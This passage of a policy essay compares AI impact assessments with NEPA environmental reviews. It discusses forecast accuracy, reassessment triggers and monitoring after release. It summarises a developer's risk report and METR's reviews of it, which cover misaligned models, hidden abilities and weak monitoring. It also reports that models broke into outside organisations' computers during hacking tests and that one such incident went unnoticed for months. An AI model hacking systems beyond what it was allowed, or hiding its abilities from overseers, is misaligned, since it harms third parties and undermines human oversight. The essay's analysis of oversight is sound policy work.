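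Buckley's sample probably makes assessors look more accurate than they are, because it includes only effects that someone predicted with a number and someone later measured. Both are more likely for simple effects, such as the amount of a pollutant at a mine. The forecasts that an AI law might require depend on the behavior of millions of users and thousands of firms. There is no reason to expect them to be accurate to within a factor of two, and for some of them a factor of a hundred, as in the earlier range for illnesses from wrong medical answers, seems more realistic.

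Both audits support requiring a developer to give each important forecast as a number or a range, with a date and a way of measuring the result, and to report the outcome in its next assessment. This would add little work and would show assessors which of their methods are reliable. Few agencies did this under NEPA, so after more than fifty years of impact statements there is little evidence about whether their forecasts were right.

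### Does a wide scope cause the delay?

The official figures on how long statements take are better than the figures on accuracy. The Council on Environmental Quality found that the 1,276 statements agencies finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Critics of NEPA usually quote this average, but a minority of very slow statements raises it. The median was three and a half years, a quarter of statements took less than 2.2 years, and a quarter took more than six.

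Costs are less well known because most agencies don't track them. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, could find good figures only for the Department of Energy. The department's contractors had charged a median of $1.4 million per environmental impact statement, and $85 million for the most expensive one.

Nobody has measured how much of this is due to scope. The Council attributed the variation to the complexity of projects, the amount of work agencies did before the official start, and suspensions for outside reasons, such as a sponsor running short of money. Scope is part of complexity, but a statement can also be slow because the site itself contains forty wetlands. Some of the lawsuits that caused further delay, like the one over the Utah railway, were about distant effects, but the figures don't separate these from disputes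 about other problems, such as a badly drawn map.

For a frontier developer, the time a study takes matters far more than the money. A study that took three and a half years would describe a model the developer had long since replaced. That is a good reason to keep the forecast short, but even a short one can include a useful page about hiring.

### Uncertainty about models that already exist

Near-term effects can also be hard to assess. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, which covers February to July 2026, deals largely with what the company's own models might do in the near future, both inside and outside the company. Its argument about misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue aims their developer did not intend, is a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed,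 and that the company would probably catch most other misalignment in time. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low. In the previous report it had called this risk "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading for computer security professionals.

Anthropic let METR examine the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported their findings in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the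 public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

A second dispute concerned whether the models had passed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the threshold. METR had far more access this time, but much of the evidence still had several plausible readings, as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. To avoid helping its competitors, Anthropic also redacted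 most of what METR had found most informative.

Experts with inside access could not settle what had already happened in one company. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. She wants companies to publish their evidence, because a field can't develop standards from judgements that outsiders have to take on trust.

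More distant questions aren't always harder to answer, so distance alone is no reason for assessors to give up on them. Nobody can say with confidence whether a model is hiding its abilities, even though the model is a file on the developer's own servers. But last month's usage figures predict quite well how many people around the world will ask the model about medicines next month. A law that limited the assessment to what happens inside the developer's company would therefore exclude some of the easiest questions while keeping some of the hardest.

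### What companies find when they look afterwards

Monitoring replaces some guesswork with records. The developer forecasts over a shorter period, tracks what happens, reports serious incidents and reassesses the model when the facts have changed enough. This works only if someone is tracking the relevant effects.

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skill. Someone had connected the test environment to the open internet by mistake, and the models had been told it was a simulation. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, which the company announced in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found them in August while gathering material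 to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

The January break-in therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the company had every transcript on its own machines. According to ai.rud.is, the risk report also described a gap in a filter against requests about chemical and biological weapons, which went unnoticed at Anthropic for eleven months. These are serious failures, and other developers may well have had worse ones that remain undiscovered. Yet the company could correct them because it had kept the records and could run a wider search when the narrow one proved inadequate, whereas nobody can go back and improve a forecast in this way. It also had a reason to reopen the matter, because an outsider was about to read the files.

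Published records of downstream use are much thinner. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average in the December 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though both the questions and the list of companies had changed. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing, and how people used the models after release and with what effects. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published studies of user conversations are useful exceptions, but each company decided what to count and when to publish.

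*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report by Tanjaya and Pratt for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes what fuller records would contain: figures on use by sector and region, research on effects such as those on jobs, reports of incidents and broken rules, and user complaints. Tanjaya and Pratt found over 70 examples of organisations doing some of this. The obstacles they list include a lack of common standards, poor incentives to share data, and the spread of models with published weights to places where nobody collects data. A law can fix the first two fairly easily by requiring the common reporting format that a joint study would need anyway.

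### When to assess again

NEPA already has a rule for facts that emerge after an impact statement is finished. The Supreme Court considered it in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), a case about a dam on Elk Creek in Oregon. The Army Corps of Engineers had written its main impact statement in 1971 and a supplement in 1980. When the dam was about a third built, opponents asked for a second supplement, citing a memo by state fish biologists, who expected more harm to fishing downstream, and a soil survey that suggested muddier water.

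The Court held that an agency must take a hard look at new information even after it has approved a project. It need not write a supplement every time, because it would then never finish its work. The duty to supplement depends on "the value of the new information to the still pending decisionmaking process". An agency must supplement its statement if part of the project remains to be done and the new information shows that this part will significantly affect the environment in a way the agency has not considered. The Corps won because it had asked independent experts about the memo and reasonably concluded that neither document met this standard.

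This rule makes sense for AI in most respects. A developer that hosts a model can change, restrict or withdraw it at any time, so new information about the model's effects nearly always has some value.

The weakness is that the Corps, which wanted to finish its dam, got to judge whether the bad news was significant. A developer during a successful launch would have the same conflict of interest, with more money at stake. The regulator should therefore set the conditions before release, as in the following illustration.

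| Case | Measure before release | Watch after release | Assess again if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong medical answer | Share of dangerous answers, as pharmacists grade them | Samples of real answers; reports from poison centres | The share doubles, or one fault has made ten people ill |
| B: hiring screen | Age bias in the original model | Employers' test results | Three employers report the same bias |
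| C: hospital attack | Steps of an attack the model can complete | Blocked attempts and successful attacks | The model completes a step it used to fail |
| D: copied model | Number of answers a copier would need | Groups of accounts that act as one customer | Someone releases a copy without safeguards |
| E: missing jobs | Entry-level tasks the model does as well as a professional | Share of use that consists of such tasks | That share rises by half within a year |

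Two people could count each condition in the last column and agree on the result. The dispute about Anthropic's early warning threshold shows that when a threshold depends on how much research has sped up, the company and its reviewers can interpret the same evidence differently, and the model may be out of date by the time they agree.

Existing laws contain parts of such a system. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger, and New York allows 72 hours. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must update their report on a model when they have reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold. But the conditions for cases B and E would not trigger any duty to report in California or New York, whose reporting duties are as narrow as the rest of their AI laws.

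Reassessment also has to take little work, or companies will avoid finding out that they need to do it. If ten illnesses obliged a developer to redo its whole assessment and suspend the model, its staff would soon become reluctant to call poison centres. For most conditions, the developer should only have to write a few pages on the effect that has changed, and the model should keep running unless the regulator objects.

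### Harm that monitoring finds too late

When a developer relies on monitoring, people are harmed until it notices and corrects the problem. If the harm is steady, the total is roughly the weekly rate multiplied by the number of weeks that takes. At the earlier illustrative rate of 500 illnesses a week from wrong medical answers, 4,000 people fall ill if the developer takes six weeks to notice the problem and two to correct the model. If it takes seven months to notice, as with the January break-in, the total is around 16,000. Testing before release that halves the rate of dangerous answers also halves both totals, so forecasting is still useful even where monitoring works well.

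For a model with published weights, the harm has no end date, because nobody can correct the copies. The duty to supplement under *Marsh* does not help here. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that an agency had no duty to supplement the environmental impact statement for a land-use plan it had already approved, because no action remained. Publishing weights is likewise a finished action, so anything the developer learns afterwards comes too late to change the decision.

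Monitoring is no better than prediction for a harm that happens all at once. If someone uses a model's help to release a dangerous virus, the first incident report comes too late to prevent the release. The assessor therefore has to rely on prediction, however poor, and use the standard of credible evidence for unlikely catastrophes to decide what to include. Anthropic's report separates reversible from irreversible threats when assessing whether the company would catch a problem in time. A law should make the same distinction and require the longest forecasts for irreversible harms.

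A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can sometimes improve its forecast by monitoring the model first. It can host the model for six months, record how people try to misuse it and what the safeguards stop, and publish only if the results are reassuring. The delay hurts researchers and small firms that need their own copy. Hosting also can't reveal every kind of misuse that would follow publication, because criminals behave differently once they can remove the safeguards and nobody is keeping a log. But the developer would have six months of evidence about real users, which the AEC never had about breeder reactors.

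Governments can wait a year or two before responding to missing entry-level jobs, because hiring falls slowly and they can pay for apprenticeships later. But if a profession trains almost no beginners for ten years, it will then have almost nobody with ten years' experience, and no subsidy can produce such people quickly.
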